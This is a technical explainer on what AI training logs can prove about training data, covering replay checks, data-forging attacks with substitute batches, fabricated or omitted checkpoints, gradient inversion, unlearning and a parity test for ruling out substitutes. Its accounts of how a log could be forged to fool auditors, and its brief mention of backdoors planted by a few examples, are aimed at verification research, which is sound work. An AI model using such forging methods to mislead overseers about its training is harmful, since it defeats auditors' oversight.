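# What a training log can and cannot prove about the data behind an AI model

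## What a training log records and which claims it is asked to support

A training log is the record of the computation that produced an AI model. Developers train modern models, including the language models behind chatbots, with a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, a little at a time in response to a large collection of examples. While it runs, the program can save copies of those numbers and record which examples it used. The developer can later give this log to an auditor, such as a customer, a regulator or another government, as evidence about the model's training data.

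Auditors want evidence about training data because testing a finished model reveals only part of what it can do. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lists what an auditor would hope to learn: how much data was used, whether it included material likely to enable harmful abilities, such as texts on writing software exploits, and whether it included data meant to make the model safer. A developer could lie about any of this. A training log is harder to fake than a bare statement because an auditor can recompute parts of it, though how much harder depends on how training works.

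### Gradient descent

A model's weights, written w, are its adjustable numbers. The model computes an output from an input and its weights, and a loss function scores that output, giving better outputs lower scores. For a typical language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, so moving every weight a little way against its entry lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before each move would take far too long. The program instead draws a small group of examples, the batch, averages their gradients and makes one update, or step:

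w_next = w − η · (average gradient of the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because the program draws its batches at random.

Different batches can produce the same weight update, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model predicts w·x for an input x, and the loss is half the squared error, so that an example (x, y) has the gradient (w·x − y)·x. Start at w = 1 with η = 0.1 and a batch of two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their gradients are −2 and 0, the average is −1, and the new weight is 1.1. The batch (1, 1) and (2, 3) has gradients 0 and −2, which give the same average and the same new weight. The update depends on the gradients only through their average, so the saved weights 1 and 1.1 fit either batch. A substitute batch is one that gives the same or nearly the same update as the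 real batch. In a large model, the average gradient has millions or billions of entries, which is much harder to match than a single number.

### What the log holds and what it leaves out

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log format meant to serve as evidence that the log's holder had trained the model, and much later work builds on it. The log contains checkpoints (copies of the weights saved every k steps), the index numbers of the examples in each batch, a short signature of those examples that keeps the developer from swapping in others later, and settings such as the learning rate. Choi and colleagues add the training code and the random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices.

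A checkpoint must contain more than the model's weights for training to be recomputed from it. Many developers train with an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to compute each update. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore saves those averages too, along with the state of the random-number generator and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, a recomputation can diverge from the original run even though the logged weights look plausible.

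*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most complete published training logs. It releases a language model of 1.6 billion weights with its whole pretraining dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 of its 80,957 training steps, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the training state at every step. The log also records that engineering problems broke the run into seven segments and that a safeguard against unstable gradients skipped ten steps. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) releases 386 full training states and code that rebuilds the order in which its models read the documents. But most of these states are 40 billion tokens (word pieces) apart, roughly 85 times the text between two OPEN-1B checkpoints for most of its run. An auditor has to process all of that text to get from one state to the next.

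Logs are weakest at the start and end of a run. Developers often finish a model with an operation that is not a gradient step. Oba and colleagues made their final model by averaging weights from saved checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, merged several runs to make the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. It also reports that the published weights of the smallest OLMo 2 model have different hashes from the checkpoint that should be the final one according to the official description. There may be an innocent explanation, but an auditor who has replayed every step of a log has yet to connect its last checkpoint to the model that people download.

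A log can also leave out the work that came before the run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) lets scientists try out designs off the record and post only the candidate they want checked. The system verifies the posted run, but Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly that it does not verify how the scientist arrived at it.

### The replay check

The obvious way to check a log is to train the model again, but this costs as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues remark that a government doing it routinely would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The comparison may also be useless, since, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, two honest runs from different random starting weights end in different and equally valid places. Short stretches are another matter. From a saved state and a known sequence of batches, a few steps come out the same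 apart from rounding, and the replay check relies on this. In the version of Jia and colleagues it goes as follows:

1. The auditor examines the starting weights. If the developer claims to have drawn them at random, they should fit the stated distribution. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. The auditor picks stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, favouring those where the weights moved furthest, because errors in a forged log should be easiest to see there.
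3. The auditor obtains the batches for each stretch and compares them with their signatures.
4. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the auditor repeats the k updates with the logged batches and settings.
5. The auditor measures the distance between the recomputed weights and the later checkpoint, and accepts the stretch if the distance is within a tolerance.

The tolerance is there because computers round. The sum of three numbers can depend on the order in which a machine adds them, and graphics processors vary that order for the sake of speed. The harmless difference that results is the reproduction error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured it for a small image classifier and found distances of about 10⁻⁸ when the original type of processor repeated a step and 10⁻⁷ when a different type did. Such figures mean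 little without knowing how far the weights travelled, so Choi and colleagues divide by that. With w_prev for the earlier checkpoint, w for the later one and ŵ for the recomputed weights, their measure is

error = ‖ŵ − w‖ / ½(‖ŵ − w_prev‖ + ‖w − w_prev‖)

Training can also be made exactly reproducible, so that no tolerance is needed. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic and reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, using matching hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues achieved exact agreement across different kinds of processor, but trained at about a fifth of the usual speed.

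Auditors normally replay a sample. If a log has N steps, of which k would fail, and the auditor replays s of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Xia and colleagues work this out for ten replays in a log of 200 steps: 5% with one bad step, about 23% with five and 41% with ten. A single bad step thus escapes nineteen times in twenty. The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the log before learning which steps the auditor would choose.

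Xia and colleagues take a pass to show only that the checked stretches of the training history agree with the records. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) similarly argues that a log from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, can be unaltered and replay exactly but still come from a procedure other than the stated one.

### Identification and the identified set

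In statistics, a quantity is identified if no two values of it yield the same observations. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) defines this formally using a model γ that assigns to each possible value θ a distribution of observable data, where θ is identified if γ(θ) = γ(θ′) only when θ = θ′. Values that produce the same data are observationally equivalent, so a value can fit the evidence without being the true one.

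Evidence can establish a fact about an unknown value without determining the value. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines a feature a(θ) as identified if all observationally equivalent values of θ give the same a(θ). For example, someone told only that two dice add up to seven knows that the faces differ, but not what they are.

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a research programme on cases where the data narrow down the answer without settling it. Molinari (2020) retells one of Manski's early examples in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. A researcher wants to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later, but can find only some of those she first interviewed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she finds 60 of 100 people, and 30 of those 60 have a home. The share is 30% if none of the missing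 40 has a home and 70% if all of them do. Her data fit any share in this range, which is called the identified set. If she assumes that the missing people resemble those she found, she can report 50%, but that precision comes from the assumption rather than the data. A larger survey wouldn't narrow the range if it lost people at the same rate. Molinari stresses that a bigger sample reduces sampling error, but an identification problem remains until someone collects a better kind of data.

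For a training log the unknown is the training history, h: the starting weights and all the data that moved them, in order. The observations are the evidence that the auditor holds, E(h), including the results of any replays. If the auditor holds the evidence e, the identified set is

I(e) = { h : E(h) = e }

where h ranges over the histories that the auditor's assumptions allow. This gives a test. A log establishes a claim only if the claim holds for every history in the identified set. If the claim fails in all of them, the log refutes it, and if it holds in some and fails in others, the question stays open. A replay with a tolerance admits every history that comes close enough, so a looser tolerance makes a larger set. The test carries the econometric definition over to audits; it is not an established auditing standard.

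The difference between sampling and identification also applies to training logs. An auditor who replays more steps is less likely to miss a bad one, but even an auditor who replays all 200 steps of a log cannot distinguish two batches that give the same update, just as a bigger survey still leaves out the missing people.

The test needs assumptions, because without them some bizarre history could always fit. Choi and colleagues require that, under a good protocol, a developer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, even with a large amount of time. This is an assumption about what developers can compute, and it is weaker than assuming that no second dataset exists. An auditor who accepts it can rule out the histories that no developer could have disguised, but has to state the assumption because the verdict depends on it.

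### What the claims say

A dataset claim is the claim that the developer trained the model on a named dataset and on nothing else. Traces of the dataset in the model can support the claim that the developer used it. Showing that the developer used nothing else is harder, because it requires an account of every step from the starting weights to the finished ones.

How exact the claim is also matters. Choi and colleagues concede that an auditor who checks only a little will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in a few examples, and they aim to catch larger deviations. Donaghy and colleagues reply that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Evidence that the dataset is roughly as stated may satisfy someone who wants to know how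 much medical text went in, but it is of little use to someone worried about sabotage.

An exclusion claim states that the developer did not use certain data, such as a novel, a set of patient records or a collection of exploit code. It has at least three readings:

- **Exact bytes.** The data appear in no batch in the form in which the claimant holds them. Suliman and colleagues work with this reading. If the logged batches are the real ones and the log is complete, a plain search settles it, though a copy with one comma changed will slip through.
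- **Near-copies.** No batch contains anything sufficiently similar. The auditor now needs a measure of similarity, a cut-off and the text itself, since ordinary hashes do not show resemblance. OPEN-1B shows how the readings come apart. Donaghy and colleagues report that their model saw no document twice, yet they left in the near-duplicates that two of their web sources share.
- **Anything derived from the source.** This takes in summaries, translations and text written by another model that had learned from the source. Searching the batches cannot settle it in general, because derivation is a fact about where a text came from. The auditor needs records from before the run.

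An exclusion claim has no clear limit if it is read to cover derived material. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on web pages that other people's classifiers had selected for quality. The examples used to train those classifiers influenced which pages were in OPEN-1B's training data, whether or not the examples themselves ever entered a batch. Many people would not call this "using" the examples, but an exclusion claim that leaves this unclear may lead to a dispute later.

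A capability claim is a claim that the developer did not train the model to have a certain ability or tendency, such as writing exploits or deceiving its users. An auditor with a perfect log of every batch may still be unable to verify this, because the claim depends on what the model learned from the data as well as on the data itself. Narrowing the claim to "no exploit code in the training set" makes it easier to check, but turns it into an exclusion claim.

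### How a log can mislead

**A developer can record the real checkpoints from a training run but list false data beside them.** Researchers call this data forging. Because the checkpoints are authentic, the forgery works only if the false batch reproduces the real update to within the tolerance. In a milder variant, the developer trains on only part of a batch but lists all of it.

A developer can invent the checkpoints in a log, so that no training led from one to the next. Statistical checks on the log as a whole may not reveal this. Nguyen and colleagues tried several statistical detectors on fabricated runs that copied the statistics of genuine training, and none could tell them from honest ones. Replaying segments of the training worked better. By their analysis, if a fraction f of the segments is invented and the auditor replays m segments at random, the chance of catching at least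 one invented segment is at least 1 − (1 − f)^m. This is about 97% when half the log is invented and the auditor replays five segments. Here too, the developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will replay.

**Real steps are missing.** Every step in the log happened, but the log omits others, so the data used in those steps are undeclared. A gap in the middle of a log tends to leave a jump between two checkpoints, which a replay can expose, but a gap at the start or end leaves no jump. In the crudest case, which Choi and colleagues mention, a developer presents the finished weights as the starting weights and so omits the entire training history. Jia and colleagues try to prevent this by testing whether the starting weights look random and by requiring a log for any earlier model, but Choi and colleagues warn that the statistical tests for randomness are loose enough to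 exploit. To check for missing steps at the end, the auditor has to compare the last checkpoint with the model that the developer delivered, and recompute any averaging or merging that came in between.

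## Theory: when different data produce the same training step

In the one-weight model, an example (x, y) has the gradient (wx − y)x. At w = 1, the examples (1, 3) and (2, 3) both have the gradient −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, either one moves the weight to 1.2, so an auditor who holds only the checkpoints 1 and 1.2 cannot tell which of them the developer used. Every other example with y = x + 2/x also has the gradient −2 at w = 1 and would produce the same step.

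Now suppose the developer trains on the same example a second time. At w = 1.2 the gradient is −1.8 for (1, 3) and −1.2 for (2, 3), so the next checkpoint is either 1.38 or 1.32. A log that shows 1.38 rules out (2, 3) and every other candidate on the curve except (1, 3) and (−1, −3). No later checkpoint can separate those two, because both have the gradient w − 3 at every w. The general formula for the gradient is wx² − xy, so an example affects this model only through x² and xy, and flipping the signs of x and y together changes neither.

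The second checkpoint helps because the developer used one example twice. If the log can list a different example at each step, then (2, 3) followed by (2, 3.3) also leads from 1 to 1.2 to 1.38. False data are therefore harder to fit to a log when the developer claims to have made several passes over a fixed dataset. Auditors of language models often lack this advantage, since runs such as OPEN-1B's never repeat a document.

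### Checkpoints that lie further apart

If every input is 1 and the learning rate stays at 0.1, each step moves the weight w a tenth of the way towards the target y. Starting from w = 0, the targets 10 and then 0 take the weight to 1 and then to 0.9. The targets 0 and then 9 leave it at 0 and then take it to 0.9. If the log holds only the starting and final weights, both histories pass a replay check, as does every pair of targets with 0.09y₁ + 0.1y₂ = 0.9. Logging the middle checkpoint as well adds a second equation, and the two together determine both targets.

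In a larger model, each checkpoint gives the auditor one equation per weight, no matter how many batches the model has trained on since the previous one. When checkpoints are further apart, the auditor therefore has the same number of equations for more unknown data. Some evidence of this effect comes from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on private data and send a server only their weight updates. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, tried to reconstruct a participant's images from the weights before and after a stretch of training. When the stretch grew from 100 to 250 steps, the measured fidelity of the reconstructions fell from 26.5 to 23.2 decibels for small colour photographs and from 25.3 to 24.4 for handwritten characters.

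Those are still recognisable pictures after 250 unseen steps, but the participant trained on the same few images repeatedly, so the endpoints provided many equations about few unknowns. A language model usually trains on new text at every step, so this result may not help auditors who have only sparse logs of its training.

Sparse checkpoints also make it harder to tell the order of the batches. Swapping the targets 10 and 0 in the example moves the endpoint from 0.9 to 1.0, a change of 10η², where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001 the change is 0.00001, against a total movement of about 0.01. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) proves more generally that, under plain gradient descent, all orders of the same batches agree to first order in the learning rate and begin to differ at second order.

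AdamW and similar optimizers behave differently, because their running averages carry earlier gradients into later steps. In the simplest case, called momentum, the weights move along the average, so an early gradient has more steps to take effect than a late one. If β is the share of the old average kept at each step, then by the end of K steps, a fraction 1 − β^(K−r+1) of the gradient from step r has taken effect. With β = 0.9, η = 0.001 and an empty average at the start, the target 10 followed by 0 moves the weight to 0.0019, while the reverse order moves it to 0.0010. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proves that order generally has a first-order effect for both momentum and AdamW. In Sweeney's tests, the variance from random reordering grew with η to the power 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83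 for AdamW.

A false order should therefore be easier to catch in a log from AdamW. A replay can detect even a second-order effect, because at η = 0.01, η² is 10⁻⁴, well above the rounding differences of a single step. If the log includes the optimizer's memory, an auditor can also use it to recover gradients. AdamW updates its running average m by the rule m_next = βm + (1 − β)g, where g is the batch's average gradient. With m from two consecutive steps, the auditor can solve for g, up to rounding. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the auditor can recover only a weighted sum of 100 gradients.

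### Why large batches resemble one another

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned such coincidences into a formal theory. Let g(w, B) be the weights that result from one update of w on the batch B, and let d measure the distance between two sets of weights. A log is valid for the tolerance ε if

d(w_next, g(w, B)) ≤ ε

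at every step, which means that it would pass a complete replay check. A dataset D′ *forges* a dataset D if the following holds for every log that exact training on D can produce from a given start: someone can replace its batches with batches from D′, leave all the checkpoints alone and still have a valid log. Two datasets are *forgeable* if each forges the other. The definition asks for more than a dishonest developer needs, since it covers all possible logs and the developer has only one to explain.

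Their main result rests on averaging. If the weights are fixed and examples are drawn at random from some distribution, the gradient of a single example varies around a mean μ with total variance s², summed over all the weights. The average gradient of b independent examples has the same mean but a variance of only s²/b. For two independent batches the variances add, so the expected squared distance between their average gradients is 2s²/b. The update multiplies gradients by η, so the expected squared distance between the two new checkpoints is 2η²s²/b. Thudi and colleagues write this as 2σ²/b, where σ² is the variance of the updated weights, here equal to η²s².

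Suppose, for example, that all inputs are 1, w = 1, and the targets are 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each gradient is +1 or −1, so s² = 1. The average gradients of two batches of 100 typically differ by about 0.14, and those of two batches of 10,000 by about 0.014. Each further decimal place of agreement requires batches 100 times larger.

Theorem 2 extends this to whole logs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a batch's update lands more than ε from the mean update is at most q = σ²/(bε²). If the real batch and a replacement both land within ε of the mean, they lie within 2ε of each other. D′ offers n batches to choose from, and the chance that all of them miss is at most qⁿ. If D can produce α different logs of at most m steps each, and q now uses the largest σ² in any of them, then D′ forges D within the tolerance 2ε with probability at least

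[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα)

As b grows, q shrinks to zero and this probability approaches 1. (The formula multiplies the steps' probabilities as if they were independent, although the same batches recur. Adding up the chances of failure instead avoids that assumption and leads to the same limit.)

Theorem 3 gives the consequence for a developer who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from a distribution in which each example has probability zero. For any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset D is part of some larger finite dataset that the developer can forge using a completely different finite dataset.

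The variance determines how large the batches must be. Setting the typical distance between two updates, √(2η²s²/b), equal to a tolerance τ gives b = 2η²s²/τ². The reproduction errors that Suliman and colleagues measured with η = 0.01 suggest a τ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ at ordinary precision. The spread s depends on the model and usually falls as the model learns to fit its data, so the table gives two illustrative values.

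| Tolerance τ | Batch size needed if s = 1 | Batch size needed if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 200 million | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 20 billion | 2 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 trillion | 200 million |

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that most of these papers use, has 60,000 training images. Random drawing could therefore meet a loose tolerance late in training, but it is unlikely to meet a strict one then, or any tolerance early in training. The table also covers only a typical single step. For Theorem 2 to guarantee better than even odds over one log of 1,000 steps, with s = 1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the batch size would need to be about 580 billion. Markov's inequality is crude, so the true requirement is surely lower, but the theorem alone does not show that a log with batches of a few hundred is vulnerable.

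The assumption that every example has probability zero suits data that vary continuously, but not digital images, because there are only finitely many of a given size. Someone who draws from a finite collection for long enough will draw the example that the new log must avoid. Excluding that example shifts the mean gradient. If it is one of 60,000 equally likely images and its gradient differs from the average by 1, the shift changes each update by about 0.01/60,000, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and bigger batches do not reduce it. An auditor with the original type of processor could notice a discrepancy of that size.

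A developer who wants to hide one example can do better than random drawing by replacing only that example and keeping the rest of the batch. The discrepancy then shrinks in proportion to 1/b instead of 1/√b. With b = 1,000, η = 0.01 and gradients that differ by 1, it is 10⁻⁵. Searching among many candidates may reduce it further, though the published searches that Suliman and colleagues tested usually left discrepancies far larger than rounding error.

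### When a gradient determines its batch

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can have exactly the same gradient. They studied fully connected networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and adds its own constant, called the bias. The networks sort inputs into classes, and a one-hot label marks the correct class with 1 and the others with 0.

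By their Proposition 1, if two batches each contain one example with a one-hot label and produce the same gradient, the two examples are identical. To prove this, let δ be the list of rates at which the loss changes with the inputs to the first layer's units. The gradient for the biases is δ itself, and the gradient for the weights is the input x multiplied by δ, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. The same division in the last layer gives that layer's input, and hence the network's output. The last layer's bias gradient is the output minus the label, so subtracting that gradient from the output gives the label.

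This result doesn't apply to the one-weight model because that model has no bias. If we add a bias c, so that the model predicts wx + c, and set w = 1 and c = 0, the gradients for w and c are −2 and −2 for the example (1, 3), and −2 and −1 for (2, 3). Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for c recovers the inputs, 1 and 2.

The division needs at least one non-zero entry in δ, a condition that *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) states and Proposition 1 leaves out. The condition can fail in networks that use ReLU, a common design in which units output zero whenever their input is negative. If an example switches off every unit in the first layer, its input can't be recovered from the gradient, because any other input with the same label that also switches them all off would produce the same gradient. This should be rare in a wide layer.

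Proposition 2 turns to larger batches, where uniqueness can fail badly. Let d be the number of input values per example, b the batch size and d₁ the number of units in the first hidden layer. If

db > d₁(d + b)

then infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient. To see why, write the inputs as a matrix X with one example per column and add a matrix of changes, P. Let W₁ hold the first layer's weights and D₁ the lists δ of all the examples, one per row. The first layer's gradient is XD₁/b. If W₁ᵀP = 0, the changes are invisible to every hidden unit, so the network's outputs and errors stay as they were, and with them all the later layers' gradients. If also PD₁ = 0, the changes cancel in the first layer's gradient. These two conditions amount to d₁b + d₁d equations for the db entries of P, and a system of this kind with more unknowns than equations always has infinitely many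 solutions.

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With 100 hidden units, the condition is 784b > 100(784 + b), or 684b > 78,400, so b must be at least 115.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some of the equations are redundant. Each column of P must lie in the null space of W₁, which has dimension at least 684. Each row must lie in the null space of D₁, which has dimension at least b − 100. That leaves at least 684(b − 100) degrees of freedom, so a batch of 101 is enough, and a smaller one may be enough if the rows of D₁ are linearly dependent. The argument covers only substitutes that keep the labels and leave every hidden unit unchanged, so a batch that does not meet the condition may still have other kinds of substitutes.

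Proposition 3 covers networks with a single layer and no hidden units. The gradient is a matrix with one row per input value and one column per class, and its rank is the number of independent rows. If the batch size exceeds this rank, infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient, and they need not resemble the original or have its labels. For ten classes the rank is at most nine, because each example's errors across the classes sum to zero, so any batch of ten or more digits meets the condition. But the labels in these substitute batches can be arbitrary numbers. An auditor would immediately reject a label that assigned an image 1.7 for the class "three" and −0.7 for the class "eight".

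Other researchers have studied the opposite case, in which a batch can be recovered from its gradient. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) notes that for networks with one hidden layer, counting parameters suggests that recovery should be possible once the hidden units outnumber the examples, although its proof needs far wider networks. *SPEAR++* (2025) relies on ReLU setting about half of the entries in D₁ to zero. With layers of 4,000 units, it recovered all 100 test batches almost perfectly when each held 150 colour images, but only 7% of batches when each held 210. With 1,000 units, it recovered every batch of 65 images and 41% of batches of 100.

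A successful recovery does not prove that no other batch fits. But if a search starts from random guesses and reaches the true images every time, that is good evidence that nothing else nearby fits. Together with Proposition 2, this suggests that the ratio of batch size to layer width strongly affects whether substitute batches exist. They are possible, at least in theory, when a narrow network is trained on large batches, and become much less likely as the network gets wider or the batches get smaller.

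### Valid pixels and real text

The substitutes in Propositions 2 and 3 consist of real numbers of unlimited precision, whereas a pixel has 256 possible values and a label must name one class. An auditor who checks the format of the data therefore rules out nearly all of the infinitely many solutions. Finding out whether any remain means checking whether the solutions include a point on a fixed grid, which is a different kind of problem from solving equations.

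Suliman and colleagues compared a randomly chosen batch with every other possible batch on very small problems. The images had four pixels with two to six permitted values each, and there were three classes and up to five images per batch. The largest search they finished covered 7.6 million batches, and they found no other batch that produced the same training step in any search. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

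The searches are weaker evidence than they seem, because coincidences are unlikely in such small cases. Even the simplest model tested has 12 weights, and at 32 bits each, these can take vastly more values than there are batches to compare. The opposite is true for large batches of images. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,510 weights, so recording its state after any update takes about 2.54 million bits. Specifying one batch of 500 valid labelled images takes about 3.13 million bits. There are therefore more possible batches than possible results, and most batches must produce exactly the same result as another batch. However, nearly all of these batches consist of random specks, so we can't infer from this count whether a batch of actual handwritten digits has a match, or how to find one.

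A replay check that allows some numerical tolerance can miss small changes to the data. Thudi and colleagues prove that if an example's update varies smoothly with its data, a close enough copy can always replace it without exceeding the tolerance. For example, if an image's gradient changes at the same rate as the pixel, altering one pixel by one grey level (1/255 of its range) in a batch of 1,000 at η = 0.01 changes the update by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. That is less than the difference caused by switching between two types of processor. Even when all the data are valid, a replay can therefore be too coarse to settle a claim that exact bytes were excluded from training, though it might still expose the replacement of a whole picture. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on how large the set of such replacements can be.

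Text leaves less room for small changes, because a token can't be altered slightly the way a shade of grey can. *DAGER* (2024) uses this to recover text exactly. A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is its hidden dimension. The gradients of certain weights in the first layer are combinations of the lists for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these combinations fill only part of the d-dimensional space, and the list for an absent token almost never falls inside that part. *DAGER* therefore tests every token in the vocabulary, then assembles those that pass into sentences using a similar test in the second layer. It recovered whole batches of up to 128 sequences.

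Once the number of tokens reaches d, the lists generally fill the whole space, so every token passes and the test fails. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) got past this limit by subtracting the contribution of each recovered sentence and then examining what remained. With up to 4d tokens, their method recovered as many as 80.2% of the sentences exactly, and every sentence it returned was correct.

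In pretraining, OPEN-1B processed roughly 4.7 million tokens per step, while models of its size typically have a hidden dimension of around 2,000. No one has recovered a batch of that size from its gradient. But the counting argument that guarantees coincidences among images doesn't guarantee any here, because the batch takes about 80 million bits to specify, at about 17 bits per token, while the model's 1.6 billion weights hold tens of billions of bits. For large text batches, it therefore remains unproven whether different data can produce the same training step.

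### Whether "trained without x" can describe the weights

Thudi and colleagues developed their theory to make a point about machine unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, for instance because a person has invoked a legal right to erasure. Exact unlearning means training again without the example. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until they are close to what retraining would have produced. Thudi and colleagues argue that neither the weights nor an ordinary log can certify that it has happened:

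1. Suppose that a dataset without the example x can forge the dataset with which the developer trained.
2. The developer's present weights are then weights that training without x could have produced, to within the tolerance.
3. If unlearning means having such weights, the model has already unlearned x, although nobody has touched it.
4. A log does not help, because the developer can present the same checkpoints with batches that omit x.
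5. "Trained without x" must therefore describe the procedure that the developer carried out, and only evidence about the procedure can support it.

They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what an output can reveal about any one person's data. This guarantee is also a property of the algorithm, and a single output cannot show whether it holds.

The conceptual part of the argument is sound, and it doesn't need results as strong as the theorems. In the one-weight model, (1, 3) and (−1, −3) give exactly the same update at every checkpoint, without a large batch. Thudi and colleagues also raise a more familiar case, in which two people contribute identical records. If one of them asks for deletion, the weights are the same whichever person's copy the developer used. If even one such pair exists, no test of the weights can be a general definition of having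 trained without x.

Their stronger claim, that logs "carry no information" about the dataset used, does not follow. Theorem 3 shows only that each dataset is part of some larger one that can be forged using another dataset, if the developer can choose the batch size. This defeats a definition meant to work for every dataset, but it does not make every log uninformative. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, a log with one example per step determines its data completely. Thudi and colleagues also note that they have not shown what the forging datasets look like, and that more restrictions on training might make them harder to find.

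Research on unlearning also supports the emphasis on procedure. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines unlearning methods that use only the current weights and the gradients of the data to be forgotten. In its experiments, Llama and Qwen language models were trained on the same stages of data in different orders, and the same unlearning method was then applied to each. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the order. So a method that doesn't use a model's training history cannot reliably reproduce the result of retraining. An auditor therefore has to know how the developer trained the model as well as which data to remove, though this doesn't show that false logs are easy to make.

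If the identified set contains one history with x and one without it, the log can neither prove nor disprove a developer's claim that x was excluded from training. The plausible deniability that Thudi and colleagues describe therefore doesn't help an innocent developer, who needs to prove that the claim is true.

It is less clear what an auditable procedure would look like. Thudi and colleagues argue that forbidding changes to a log is not enough, since a developer can write a new one. They favour verifiable computation, in which the developer proves that a stated calculation took place. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses such proofs for unlearning while keeping the data private, and adds defences against two published ways of choosing substitute batches. But such a proof shows only that the developer computed an update from certain data, and the developer could produce one for a substitute batch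 by running the calculation on it afterwards. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that the auditor also needs evidence of where the data came from, and they leave open how to provide it.

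## Theory: how rare such substitute data are

Even if a substitute batch exists, a developer may have no realistic chance of finding it. Two lines of work study how rare substitutes are. The first gives a test that can prove, for a single training step and a fixed collection of data, that no other batch produces exactly the same update. The second estimates how much of the space of possible data produces nearly the same update as a chosen example.

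### Ruling out exact substitutes at one step

The test comes from Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), in a chapter that is joint work with Ivica Nikolić and others. Baluta frames the problem as a game in which an auditor trains a model on a dataset D of m examples and gives a forger the weights after each step and the batches used. For one randomly chosen step, the forger must then find a different batch of the same size, also drawn from D, that leads to exactly the same next weights. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, for example, allow about 10³²⁰ batches of 100, which is far too many to try.

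The problem can be written as an equation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i at the checkpoint, and let rᵢ be 1 if the logged batch contains that example and 0 if it does not. Let r̂ᵢ do the same for the forger's batch. The two batches have the same total gradient if

Σ zᵢgᵢ = 0, where zᵢ = rᵢ − r̂ᵢ

Each zᵢ is −1, 0 or 1. If the equation's only solution is all zeros, D contains no substitute. Searching directly for a nonzero solution looks intractable, because closely related problems are known to be hard. Baluta therefore checks a simpler condition that is enough to rule one out.

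The condition depends on whether numbers are odd or even. Suppose the computer stores gradients in fixed-point form, with a set number of binary digits after the point. In units of the last digit, every entry is a whole number, and the last digit shows whether it is odd. A sum that equals zero is even in every entry. Adding a number has the same effect as subtracting it on whether a total is odd, so the signs don't matter. The forger can therefore succeed only if some selection of the gradients has an even total in every entry.

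Baluta gives an example with the gradients (1, 2, 3.75), (−2, 1.25, 2) and (0.25, 2, 1). Measured in quarters, they are (4, 8, 15), (−8, 5, 8) and (1, 8, 4). Each has one odd number, in a different position. The positions of the odd numbers in a batch's total therefore show which of these examples it contains, so no two different batches of them have the same total gradient.

For a real dataset, a program records the last digits in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each weight and a column for each example. It then computes the table's rank, the number of independent columns, by Gaussian elimination with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. A rank of m proves that no substitute exists in D, by Baluta's Theorem 7. A lower rank leaves the question open, because different gradients can have the same last digit, as 2 and 4 do in binary.

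Baluta ran the test on 25 checkpoints of LeNet5, a small image classifier trained on MNIST, and on 30 checkpoints of two other small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs. At a precision of 26 bits, all 55 passed. Testing a checkpoint took about 21 minutes on average for networks with millions of weights.

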